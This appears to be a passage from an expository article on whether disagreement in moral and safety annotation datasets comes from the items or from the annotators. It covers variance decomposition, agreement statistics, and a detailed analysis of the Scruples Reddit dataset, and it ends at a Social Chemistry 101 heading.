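# Does disagreement in moral and safety datasets come from the items or from the annotators?

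## What it would mean for disagreement to come from items or from annotators

Annotation attaches human judgments to data so that researchers can train a computer system on them or test it against them. In moral and safety datasets these judgments are evaluative, such as whether an anecdote's author behaved wrongly or whether a chatbot's replies in a conversation are unsafe. The thing being judged, whether an anecdote, a moral rule, a comment or a conversation, is an item, and a person who judges items is an annotator. Disagreement is variation among annotators' answers to the same item, and moral and safety questions produce a great deal of it.

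Disagreement could come from the items, some of which may be hard for anyone who reads them. It could also come from the annotators, who may differ in stable ways, perhaps along lines of politics, religion, race or country, so that an item's label depends on who labels it. Or particular people may react to particular items, with no general tendency among the items or the annotators. A project can rewrite or drop items that cause disagreement, or flag them as unsettled. If the disagreement comes from the annotators, editing the items will not help, and choosing annotators means deciding whose standards the system learns.

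### How labels are collected, and why dissent counted as error

A typical project begins with a list of permitted answers and written guidelines. The organizers hire annotators, often through a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. They then combine the answers on each item, usually by majority vote, into a gold label, a single answer that later users of the dataset treat as correct. Many projects, however, collected only one answer for most items. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), an early critique of this procedure, describes a standard practice in which one person labels each example, often for more than 90 percent of the data, and several people label the small remainder so that the organizers can measure agreement.

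One approach treats annotators as measuring instruments. It assumes that each item has one right answer, so when two annotators differ, at least one is wrong, and low agreement means that the task was badly defined or the annotators were badly trained. Dawid and Skene gave this approach its classic mathematical form in 1979, and *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on the subject, traces a long line of later methods back to it. In Dawid and Skene's model, each item has a hidden true label and each annotator has personal error rates. The algorithm guesses the true labels, uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator errs, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This works well for many purposes, but the model defines any departure from the hidden label as an error, so it cannot represent a legitimate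 difference of view, whatever the data.

The usual response to low agreement was to lengthen the guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without making the labels better. One of their examples comes from a project whose guidelines took more than a year to write. Because the guidelines treated geographic relations as static, annotators had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital, even though the sentence was about her coming somewhere else to get away from it.

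Money can have the same effect as rules. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they have learned that an unusual one may cost them their payment. The review openly argues for a thesis and does not estimate how much agreement arises this way. Still, its account is a reason to be careful with agreement figures, because fear of losing pay can hide real disagreement, just as careless work can make annotators look more divided than they are.

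### The perspectivist claim

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between annotators carries information about viewpoints, and that dataset builders should keep it rather than average it away. It grew out of work on medical text rather than morality. Aroyo and Welty asked crowds of annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence calling antibiotics the first line of treatment for typhus, but people split over one reporting that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War against the insects that carry typhus. A close reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, while a quicker reader sees no such statement. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal."

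In that case, disagreement signaled a property of the sentence. Aroyo and Welty also scored annotators on how far each one departed from the crowd and whether each had like-minded colleagues. They counted someone who regularly disagreed with the crowd and agreed with nobody else in particular as a low-quality worker. This is a sensible filter for spam, but it treats dissent as a viewpoint only when other people share it, so an annotator with a sincere but rare outlook would fail.

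Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing answers cannot all be valid. Plank distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, which may come from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion, or a question with more than one correct answer. If disagreement simply means differing answers, it includes errors and all these kinds of variation, and most of the difficulty is in telling them apart.

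*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) sets out the perspectivist program and distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. A weak perspectivist collects many labels for each item but may later combine them into one. This version even includes meetings where experts discuss their views and agree on a single answer. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels through the training and testing of the system. Many later researchers have gone further and built systems that predict how a given annotator or demographic group would answer.

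Basile and colleagues don't define either version in terms of groups, so one could keep every label while believing that the variation is only whim. Their reasons for keeping the labels do depend on viewpoints, however. They want to give a voice to people who hold minority views, and they cite an experiment on hate speech in which researchers clustered annotators by their answers and found patterns that pointed to the annotators' social backgrounds. The name therefore covers both a policy of keeping the labels and an empirical claim that the labels reflect real differences of viewpoint. The policy is easy to adopt and defend even if the claim is false. The claim requires the differences between annotators to be stable and to form a consistent pattern across items, which may not be true of a given dataset. Basile and colleagues themselves list as open problems how to separate subjectivity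 from error and when it is possible to do so at all.

### Causes of disagreement and the places where it shows

Several authors have classified the causes of disagreement. Aroyo and Welty used the "triangle of reference" from the theory of signs, whose corners are a sign, an interpreter and the thing the sign refers to. In their version, these are the sentence, the worker and the set of relations the worker could choose from. Xu and Jurgens sort causes into data, task and annotator factors. They also describe a 2023 scheme by Sandri and others that divides disagreement about offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

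Such lists are useful for thinking up explanations, but a dataset has no column for causes. It has items, annotators and answers. The causes also mix, as Xu and Jurgens point out: an ambiguous phrase may divide readers precisely because people from different backgrounds resolve it differently. A statistical analysis asks something more modest, namely where in the table of answers the variation sits. It splits each answer into a sum:

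> answer = overall mean + item + annotator's strictness + group-by-item interaction + remainder

Suppose annotators rate wrongness from 0 to 10, and the average over all answers is 5. An anecdote about a man who lies to his sister averages 3, so its item term is −2. One annotator's ratings average one point above everyone else's across all items, so her strictness is +1. Strictness is a general tendency to answer "wrong" or "unsafe" more often than others do, and it may be hers alone or common in her group. Members of her group rate this anecdote 1.5 points higher than their general strictness would predict. This is a group-by-item interaction, a difference between groups that appears on some items and is absent or reversed on others. Together these give 5 − 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5. She answers 6, so the remainder is 0.5.

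Part of the remainder is idiosyncratic disagreement, meaning her own lasting reaction to this anecdote, which neither her strictness nor her group explains. The rest is noise, such as a slip of the mouse, a misread instruction or a passing mood. Only asking her again can separate the two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses one term for an annotator's stable reading of a particular item and another for momentary fluctuation. Both parts can be large even in politics, where camps are supposed to be strong. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability* (Lauderdale, Vivyan and Hanretty, 2018) splits the variation in Americans' opinions on prominent political issues in this way. It attributes about one seventh to a single ideological dimension, three sevenths to people's own idiosyncratic preferences, and the remaining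 three sevenths to unstable answers.

*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* does not count the term for strictness as personal taste, because a person who gives high ratings throughout may see more of the quality in question or may use the scale differently.

The item term is the easiest to misread. It measures how much items differ in ways that annotators agree on. If every annotator rated a murder 10 and a white lie 2, the item term would account for all the variation, and there would be no disagreement. A large item share is therefore evidence of consensus. The claim that disagreement is item-driven is different. It means that annotators' answers vary more on some items than on others. If items explain 60 percent of the variance, that 60 percent reflects agreement about how the items differ, not disagreement caused by hard items.

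When answers are yes or no, a difference between annotators can look like a property of an item. Suppose four annotators give every anecdote in a set the same seriousness score from 0 to 10, but call an anecdote "wrong" only if it scores above 2, 4, 6 and 8 respectively. An anecdote at 1 gets no votes for "wrong", one at 5 gets two, and one at 9 gets four. Of these three, only the anecdote at 5 divides the annotators, even though they differ only in strictness. The same disagreement can therefore be described either as a hard item or as a difference between lenient and severe annotators.

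### Three tables with the same tally

Annotators A and B belong to group 1, and C and D to group 2. They judge two items and split 2–2 on each. Here are three ways that could happen.

| Annotator (group) | Table one, item 1 | Table one, item 2 | Table two, item 1 | Table two, item 2 | Table three, item 1 | Table three, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | wrong | wrong | wrong | fine | wrong | fine |
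| B (1) | wrong | wrong | fine | wrong | wrong | fine |
| C (2) | fine | fine | wrong | fine | fine | wrong |
| D (2) | fine | fine | fine | wrong | fine | wrong |

In table one, group 1 is strict and group 2 is lenient, and this difference accounts for every answer. In table two, all four people say "wrong" exactly once and each group splits on each item, so group membership explains none of the answers. In table three, everyone again says "wrong" once, so the two groups have the same average, but they take opposite sides on both items. This is a pure group-by-item interaction. An analyst who compared only the groups' averages would report that group membership makes no difference.

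Every item in the three tables splits two votes to two. If a dataset records only how many people chose each answer, no statistical method can distinguish the three explanations. Annotator identifiers, which link one person's answers across items, are enough to identify table one. They do not separate table two from table three, because swapping the names B and C turns one into the other. The dataset must also record who belongs to which group. Whether anyone can answer the question therefore depends partly on whether researchers follow Plank's appeal to release individual labels, with identifiers and background information where they can do so responsibly.

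An analysis that finds "no group pattern" can rule out only the groupings that the dataset records. In table two, A and C answer alike, and so do B and D. Perhaps A and C are parents and B and D are not, but the analysis would miss this pattern if the dataset doesn't record who has children.

Two items are also far too few to rule out chance. If the four annotators had tossed coins and each item had split 2–2, there would still be a one in eighteen chance of the groups taking opposite sides as they do in table three. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, address both problems. They give an example like table three, a discussion in which two groups disagree about which of two comments is toxic, and show that pooling the comments hides the conflict. They instead measure how far a group's answers fall into separate clusters on each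 item, and only then average across items. As a baseline, they assign annotators at random to groups of the same sizes as the real ones and measure how much clustering remains. They report that most items keep some polarization that no way of dividing up the annotators would explain.

Tables one and three are also extreme because the members of each group agree completely. Real groups can differ on average without their members sharing a view. In *Analytic Racecraft*, the psychologist Joel Martinez analyzed how 1,211 people of different racial categories rated anti-immigrant tweets for racism. Average ratings differed between the categories, but people within each category disagreed much more than they agreed. According to PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, people within a category disagreed as much as the participants as a whole. Such a difference in averages is real, but "the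 view of group 1" would be a poor description of it, and it would help little in guessing what any one member thinks.

### Entropy and agreement coefficients

Work on disagreement often uses two summary numbers. The first is entropy, which measures how spread out the answers to a single item are. It is the sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all the answers, with the sign reversed, where *p* is the share of annotators who gave each answer. For four annotators answering a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.81 if they split three to one, and 1, the maximum, if they split evenly.

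Entropy computed from a few votes is an unreliable measure of how much people disagree about an item. If nine in ten people would call an action wrong, four annotators drawn at random will still disagree about a third of the time. An item is contested only if annotators split more than chance in a small sample would produce, and finding such items takes more than three or four answers each. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers on their medical sentences stabilized at around 15 annotators per sentence. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for questions with two possible answers.

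An agreement coefficient describes a whole dataset. It starts from the probability that two annotators give the same answer to an item and corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

> coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are the common variants, and they differ mainly in how they compute chance agreement and what data they accept. In each of the three tables above, two of the six pairs of annotators agree on each item, so observed agreement is one third. Half of all answers are "wrong," so chance agreement is one half, and Fleiss's kappa is −0.33 for all three tables. The entropy is also 1 on every item. Both numbers measure how much annotators disagree, but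 not who disagrees with whom.

### Random intercepts and crossed designs

To estimate how much of the variation comes from items and how much from annotators, researchers usually fit a multilevel model, a regression that gives each item and each annotator its own baseline, called a random intercept. The model assumes that the annotators' baselines follow a bell curve around zero and estimates the width of that curve. It does the same for the items. A wide curve for annotators means that some are much stricter than others. The model also pulls extreme baselines toward the middle when few answers support them, so an annotator who judged only three items and called all three wrong is not rated as extremely strict.

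Item intercepts and annotator intercepts both matter in a regression. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) stress in *Who and What?* that every label belongs to both an item and an annotator, and that an analysis that ignores either will overstate its evidence. If ten conservatives judge 50 items each, they give 500 answers, but there are still only ten of them. A regression without annotator intercepts treats the 500 answers as independent, so a couple of severe annotators can make conservatives in general look severe. Maurer and colleagues compare their study with three earlier regression studies of offensive language. Two of these had neither intercept, and one had an intercept for items only.

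The item intercept captures consensus when the model's outcome is the answer itself, as explained above, but it captures item-driven disagreement when the outcome is whether an annotator *departed from the majority*. In that case it measures how much more departure there is on some items than on others. Chew and colleagues ran this second kind of analysis on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The baseline log-odds of departing from the consensus varied more across items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than across annotators (0.30). Items that the researchers flagged as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of a departure, but this result is partly circular because they derived the flag from the annotation patterns themselves.

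Chew and colleagues then used the model to predict a different outcome, whether annotators rejected their own earlier answers. Two months after the original work, the same annotators had reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. This time the result reversed, and the variation was mostly between annotators, with a standard deviation of 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across items. Chew and colleagues also found that certain pairs of annotators regularly endorsed each other's reasoning, and they take the two findings together as a sign that the task has several individual truths rather than one shared truth. Four annotators are little evidence for such a broad claim, and a tendency to reject one's own answers differs from disagreement with others. They concede that regular agreement between two annotators doesn't prove that there are several truths, since the two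 may share a shortcut or have learned from the same training examples.

The cleanest data for such models come from a crossed design, in which every annotator judges every item. The main example in the safety field is DICES, for which the same 104 people rated 350 chatbot conversations. If each item instead goes to a different small group, many "unsafe" votes may mean that the conversation is bad or that its annotators are strict. Most datasets lie between these two designs. In the hate speech corpus that Maurer and colleagues analyzed, 1,385 annotators covered 3,556 comments, with about four annotators per comment. A model can estimate annotators' strictness from such data because each annotator overlaps with different people on different comments. But the data provide little evidence about group-by-item interactions, since a single comment may have been rated by only one member of one group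 and three of another.

### Every share of variance belongs to a sample

Researchers often report the percentage of variance that comes from items and the percentage that comes from annotators. These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers include in the study. Suppose the variance between items is 1, the variance in annotators' strictness is 1, and the remaining variance is 2. Items and strictness then each account for 25 percent of the total. If the researchers add some murders and some harmless remarks, so that the variance between items rises to 7, the item share rises to 70 percent and the strictness share falls to 10 percent, even though the annotators differ in strictness as much as before.

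Experiments on first impressions of faces support this. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) found that observers had a larger share of variance in common when the photographs were more diverse and when the question called for yes or no instead of a rating on a scale. Shared variance was larger than idiosyncratic variance for directly visible qualities such as masculinity, while the reverse was true for trustworthiness. Moral wrongness seems closer to trustworthiness, although these experiments did not test it. These results imply that a collection of anecdotes chosen because people disagree about them will show a small item share almost by construction, and that datasets with different answer scales are not directly comparable.

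The number of annotators also limits how reliable the scores can be. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyzes a benchmark in which three people rated the emojis that language models produced for various sentences. Annotator identity made up 29.1 percent of the variance among the random factors, the interaction of item and annotator 22.9 percent, and item difficulty only 7.3 percent. Adding sentences averages out the differences between sentences, but not the differences in how strictly the three annotators rate. With three annotators, no number of sentences would make the scores reliable by the conventional standard; with the existing 290 items, it would take 27 annotators. Estimates of how much annotators differ are themselves very rough when they come from only three people.

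The choice of people, like the choice of items, can hide a difference. In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks studied which beings people consider worthy of moral concern. The preprint, *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, reports that the 836 participants' judgments varied substantially with the being judged, the person judging, and the combination of the two. It found few differences between the four countries sampled, which were the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Country might have accounted for a larger share of the variance in a wider selection of countries, and a study confined to the Netherlands could not have detected any variance between countries.

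## Scruples: 32,766 anecdotes judged by Reddit users

On r/AmItheAsshole, a user-run forum on the website Reddit, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with a verdict, usually an abbreviation such as YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"), and often a reason. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, collected posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and the verdicts on them. They wanted computer systems to predict how a community's verdicts on a story would divide, not only which verdict would win. They concluded that many situations are "naturally divisive," which attributes the disagreement to the items.

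### Forum stories and paired actions

The larger part of the dataset, the Anecdotes, contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments, with the forum's commenters as annotators. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, to keep the judgments relevant and independent. They used text-matching rules to find the verdict in each reply and sorted the verdicts into five labels. The shares below come from 2,500 of the stories.

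| Label | Forum abbreviation | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The author is in the wrong | YTA | 29.8% |
| Someone else is in the wrong | NTA | 54.4% |
| Everybody is in the wrong | ESH | 4.8% |
| Nobody is in the wrong | NAH | 8.9% |
| More information needed | INFO | 2.1% |

Each story has a vote count for each label but no record of who voted. The median story has eight votes, but a few have thousands more.

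Nearly all the users who judged one anecdote agreed. Its author, whose building has little parking, had told a man who didn't live there that he couldn't park, then found his car there again and asked whether it would be wrong to have it towed without warning. Fourteen people sided with the author, nobody sided with the driver, and one wanted more information. Users were split on another anecdote, whose author had kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven people said the author was in the wrong and eight said the author was not.

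Some of the disagreement comes from the set of labels. An annotator who answers NTA and another who answers NAH both clear the author, but their answers count as different. About 63 percent of judgments use a label that clears the author, and about 35 percent use one that blames the author.

The other part of the dataset, the Dilemmas, consists of 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the titles of the stories. Lourie and colleagues paired the actions at random and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose the less ethical one. Five people judged each pair, and ten judged each pair in the portions set aside for tuning and testing. All five annotators in one case thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Another panel split three to two over whether it was worse to make a roommate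 pay for shared food or to be hurt that a friend had an abortion. (The forum's titles also supplied 30,000 situations for *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of moral rules, which leaves out the forum's votes.)

### A model without annotators

Lourie and colleagues describe the votes with a Dirichlet-multinomial model. Each story has its own set of probabilities, one for each label, which give the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would pick that label. Nobody observes these probabilities. The votes on the story are independent draws from them, like repeated rolls of a loaded five-sided die:

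> probabilities for story *i* ~ Dirichlet(α)
>
> votes on story *i* ~ Multinomial(probabilities for story *i*, number of votes)

The Dirichlet distribution in the first line describes how the probabilities vary from story to story. It has one parameter for each label, together written as α, which act like imaginary votes that every story receives before the real ones. Lourie and colleagues chose the α that makes the tallies in the whole dataset most probable. To estimate a story's probabilities, the model adds the story's real votes to the imaginary ones.

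Suppose there were only two labels, and α came out as one imaginary vote for "wrong" and two for "not wrong." Before any real votes, the estimated share of annotators who would answer "wrong" is one third. If five people then vote "not wrong," the totals become one and seven, and the estimate falls to 12.5 percent. The imaginary vote for "wrong" keeps the estimate above zero, since five real votes don't show that nobody would condemn the author. A larger α would mean that stories differ less from one another, so a few votes on any one of them would change its estimate less. With ten and twenty imaginary votes, the same five real votes would lower the estimate only from 33 to 29 percent.

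This is a sensible treatment of small samples, but it contains no term for the annotator. Each story has its own probabilities, which are the same for everyone who votes on it. In the case of the author who kept quiet about the cheating friend, every reader may have felt torn and could have gone either way. Or half the readers may put loyalty to friends first in any similar story, while the other half put honesty first. The model describes both cases with the same probabilities, near one half. Because it assumes that all disagreement comes from the items, a good fit can't be evidence for that assumption. Even a better model couldn't use the published tallies to tell the two cases apart, for the reason that the three tables in the previous section illustrate.

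Lourie and colleagues also built the Dirichlet-multinomial model into the final layer of their prediction systems. An output of 0.5 from an ordinary classifier could reflect uncertainty about which answer everyone will choose, or a confident prediction that people will split evenly. The added layer usefully separates model uncertainty from human disagreement, but it doesn't separate one source of human disagreement from another.

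### The highest attainable score

If people split over a story, no system can predict every vote on it. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an ideal predictor, an "oracle" that has each story's true probabilities but not the votes cast. They call the estimate BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. To compute it, they combine α with each story's votes, as above, draw one plausible set of probabilities, and score it as the oracle's prediction against the actual votes. The BEST score is the average over thousands of repetitions.

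They report it as a macro F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases for each label and then averages over the labels, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. On the Anecdotes, BEST was 0.707 and the human score was 0.490. On the Dilemmas the two were much closer, at 0.846 and 0.804. (The strongest systems of the time, which used a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, scored about 0.30 and 0.78. These figures are now of historical interest only.)

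The distance between 0.707 and 1 depends on how many people voted as well as on how morally ambiguous the stories are. Suppose 60 percent of forum users would blame the author of some story. The oracle's best guess is "author," but a majority of five randomly chosen voters will choose differently 32 percent of the time. With several hundred voters, the oracle would nearly always name the winning label, even though people would disagree just as much. The human score has a related problem, because anyone who holds the minority view will miss the majority label. Lourie and colleagues consider human performance misleadingly low on ambiguous tasks.

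In simulations, BEST came within about 1 percent of the oracle's true F1 score under most conditions, and within about 3 percent when each item had only three votes. The simulations did not include annotators who differ in strictness. The method also assumes that votes are independent and that the number of votes on a story is unrelated to how people voted. The last assumption would fail if, for example, outrageous stories drew more votes.

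BEST is therefore an upper bound only for predictors that have no information about who is voting. If annotators differ in stable ways, a predictor that uses information about them could exceed BEST on their individual votes.

### What eight votes can show

If 90 percent of forum users would give a story the same verdict, eight randomly chosen users would all give it 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). Exactly one would dissent 38 percent of the time, and two or more would dissent 19 percent of the time. A 6–2 tally is therefore compatible with broad agreement, and at least half the Anecdotes have eight votes or fewer.

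Some of the examples that Lourie and colleagues print have this problem. They call a story about not tipping on takeout orders divisive because it split 3–2. If 80 percent of people agreed about tipping, a panel of five would still split 3–2 about a quarter of the time. Another story, about a gym-goer who does a whole workout on one machine, counts as clean-cut, although its leading label won only five of nine votes. In a third story, someone answers a stranger's request for a hookup with the address of a Holocaust museum. That story counts as divisive, although its leading label won 38 of 62 votes, a larger share than in the gym story.

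Other tallies are much harder to explain by chance. If 90 percent of people agreed about the friend's infidelity, a split as close as 7–8 would occur about three times in 10,000. Stories with more votes give firmer evidence. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) started with 102,998 posts from the same forum and kept the 9,998 with at least 50 verdicts. They reduced the labels to whether or not the poster was at fault, and picked 135 posts averaging about 400 verdicts each. In 105 of these, the minority held between 30 and 50 percent of the votes. With 50 voters and 90 percent agreement, a minority that large would appear less than once in 10,000 tries.

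Lourie and colleagues are right that the forum has contested items, but how common they are is less clear. Chen and colleagues deliberately picked closely divided posts, so their 105 out of 135 isn't an estimate for the whole forum. The Anecdotes with few votes can't settle the question either.

### Which conflicts split the forum

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, studied 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. They developed a list of 29 types of dilemma, had people label about 5,000 posts, and trained a system to label the rest. On average, 31 percent of the verdicts on a post condemned its author. The figure was highest for cheating in a situation that calls for trust or cooperation (45 percent), followed by deliberate dishonesty and passing judgment on others (both 43 percent). It was 39 percent for intentional harm and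 lowest, at 24 percent, for failing to do something that another person wanted or expected within a relationship, such as declining a relative's request.

These averages show which types people condemn most, but not which types divide them most. A condemnation rate of 45 percent could mean that every cheating story splits the forum almost evenly, or that everyone condemns the same 45 percent of those stories and excuses the rest, with no disagreement. Even for the most condemned type, condemning verdicts are a minority, so most of the stories can't be ones that everyone condemns.

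For a 2021 master's thesis, Sara De Candia sorted posts by hand into family, friendship, work, society and romance. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) reports that De Candia found the most controversy in posts about society, which covered politics, racism and gender. People's prior commitments are likely to matter most on these topics, so even when a kind of item reliably causes disagreement, the reason may be differences between annotators.

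Topic alone probably won't identify contested items very well. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) found 47 topics on the forum, with most dilemmas combining at least two, such as family and money. The final verdicts did not follow in any simple way from the moral concerns in the stories.

### Who votes, and what they have already read

All of these figures describe people who chose which posts to comment on. A post about weddings may attract people with strong opinions about weddings, and they may disagree more, or less, than a random sample would. Reddit's users also tend to be young. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure of 44 percent between 18 and 29.

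The posters select themselves as well. People who are sure they acted rightly have little reason to ask, and neither do people who know they did something terrible. This removes many items on which everyone would agree, so the forum's level of disagreement doesn't carry over to moral questions in general. In a sample of posts that *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021) analyzes, more than twice as many posters were women as men, and NTA outnumbered YTA eight to one. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) suggest that their own data from the forum may lean toward NTA because commenters dislike using the harsher label or because posters describe themselves too kindly. If posters slant their stories, some of the disagreement may be about how far to trust the narrator rather than about the ethics of the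 act.

Yudkin and colleagues compared the forum with a representative sample of 510 Americans, who described times they had worried about being in the wrong. Other participants then rated the wrongness of what was described. Across the 29 types, these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the forum's condemnation rates. This supports using the forum's averages as a rough guide to what Americans condemn, but it doesn't show that Americans in general would disagree about the same stories, or as much.

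Commenters can also read earlier comments before they vote. Lourie and colleagues note that the reply form appears above the comments, which may slightly reduce their influence. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of other people's votes on 2,159 paid participants. Each read two of the 135 dilemmas and gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Some participants then saw how the forum had split, while a control group instead chose a topic label for each dilemma, and everyone answered again. Participants switched verdicts or became less confident in 5.3 percent of answers in the control group and 15.9 percent among those who saw the split. The latter figure was 27.3 percent for participants who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9 percent for those in the majority. If forum users react the same way, those who see earlier comments dissent less often than they would if they voted independently.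 The effect on the forum could be quite different in size, however, because the participants had already committed themselves to an answer and saw percentages instead of arguments.

Evidence from the forum itself is less straightforward. Users can upvote comments they agree with, and after 18 hours the site displays the most upvoted verdict beside the post. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, followed 4,695 discussions before and after this point. Once the official verdict appeared, people posted fewer verdicts and the mix changed, but the average entropy stayed about the same. Goglia and colleagues take this as a sign that users do not conform. But the first comments are visible long before the eighteenth hour, so any pressure to conform could have had most of its effect by then. Only 1 percent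 of users posted a new verdict afterward, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people before and after.

Scruples counts only comments, so it misses readers who upvote a comment they agree with instead of writing their own. Chen and colleagues also counted only comments, because upvotes tend to accumulate on the majority's side. Counting upvotes instead would still leave out some people who have an opinion.

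The paid annotators of the Dilemmas judged in a more controlled setting, but Lourie and colleagues vetted them with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a program that scores annotators' reliability by how well they agree with one another. Like Aroyo and Welty's filter for low-quality workers, this vetting can remove sincere people with rare views along with those who click at random. It therefore makes annotators look more alike than they are, and some of the unanimous panels in the Dilemmas may be unanimous because of it.

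### Studies that keep track of the commenter

Lourie and colleagues linked annotators' answers across items in one analysis. They put 20 of the Dilemmas to 1,000 additional annotators and tested whether a few hidden traits could account for the pattern of answers. Moral foundations theory inspired the test. It holds that people differ in how much weight they give a small number of basic concerns, such as care and fairness. If annotators had such stable outlooks, their answers to some dilemmas should help predict their answers to others. The traits explained little, which seems to count against the idea that shared viewpoints drive the disagreement.

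There are two reasons not to rely on this result. First, the actions were paired at random. Lourie and colleagues suggest that annotators struggled to compare actions from unrelated contexts when neither was clearly worse, so their answers may contain a lot of guesswork. Second, the standard of comparison is a model that reproduces the exact frequency of every complete set of answers in the data. Twenty questions with two possible answers allow more than a million different sets, so most of the 1,000 annotators probably gave a set that nobody else gave. The model therefore reproduces their slips and guesses along with their opinions, and real but moderate differences in outlook would explain only a small part of what it captures.

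Plepi and colleagues later returned to the forum and recorded who wrote each comment. They collected 210,000 YTA and NTA verdicts from 13,000 annotators, each of whom had given more than five. They trained systems to predict an annotator's verdict from the post's title and information about the annotator, such as a numerical summary of the person's other comments. They then varied the training data.

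When the training data included other people's verdicts on the same post, the best system was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for always answering NTA. It did just as well on annotators who were absent from the training data. On new posts, no system beat the 71 percent from always answering NTA. Having seen the post in training thus helped far more than having seen the annotator. But the 86 percent accuracy, like a large item share of variance, reflects consensus, and the disagreement is mainly in the remaining 14 percent.

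The simplest system's only information about each annotator was an identification number, which is uninformative if it never appeared in training. Comparing the system's accuracy for familiar and new annotators therefore gives a rough estimate of how much knowing the annotator improves prediction. On posts that appeared in training, the system was right 85.1 percent of the time for familiar annotators and 84.3 percent for new ones, a difference of 0.8 points.

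Plepi and colleagues also report that information about the annotator helps most with conflicts between family members and least with those between strangers or co-workers. Their best F1 scores on new posts, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 67.9 for family, 64.6 for other close relationships and 61.6 for distant ones. The system with only identification numbers scored lower but in the same order, with 64.5, 61.2 and 58.9, so the improvement was 3.4 points for both family and other close relationships and 2.7 for distant ones. Most of the difference between the categories may arise because family conflicts are easier to predict, whoever is judging.

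Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, studied the 30 most frequent commenters, who gave 298 to 965 verdicts each. Their baseline systems learned from each person's earlier verdicts and reached F1 scores of 58.6 and 59.1. Adding the person's past comments on similar topics and candidate moral rules for each situation raised the score to 61.05. This gain of about two points understates how much knowing the person helps, since the baselines already had that person's record of verdicts. People who comment this often are hardly typical, and the 30 seldom judged the same posts: their 14,391 verdicts cover 9,663 situations, or about 1.5 verdicts per situation.

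Unlike the two earlier studies, Henderson and colleagues include a comparison with a system that has no information about the annotator. They used the data of Plepi and colleagues, added 3.6 million other comments by the same people, and tested only on new posts.

| What the system knew about the annotator | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
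| Up to five comments mentioning age, gender or identity | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Five comments most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6 |

The best version improved accuracy by 4.4 points and F1 by 6.6. Comments with demographic information did little better than random ones. Using 30 similar comments instead of five lowered the F1 score to 59.2, apparently because the extra ones were less relevant. If people differed mainly in general strictness, a few random comments from each person should have shown much of that difference. Knowing what someone had said about a similar conflict did help, which suggests that each person's reactions depend on the kind of item.

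But a comment on a similar conflict also gives information about how people in general judge such conflicts. Someone who wrote that a bride was right to exclude a rude uncle may be expressing a personal view of weddings or the forum's usual one. Giving the system a stranger's comments on similar conflicts would distinguish the two explanations. The systems in these studies were also small, and a stronger one might learn more from the same histories. The best accuracy, 71.4 percent, is about what one would get by always answering NTA.

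## Social Chemistry 101: agreement with everyday moral rules

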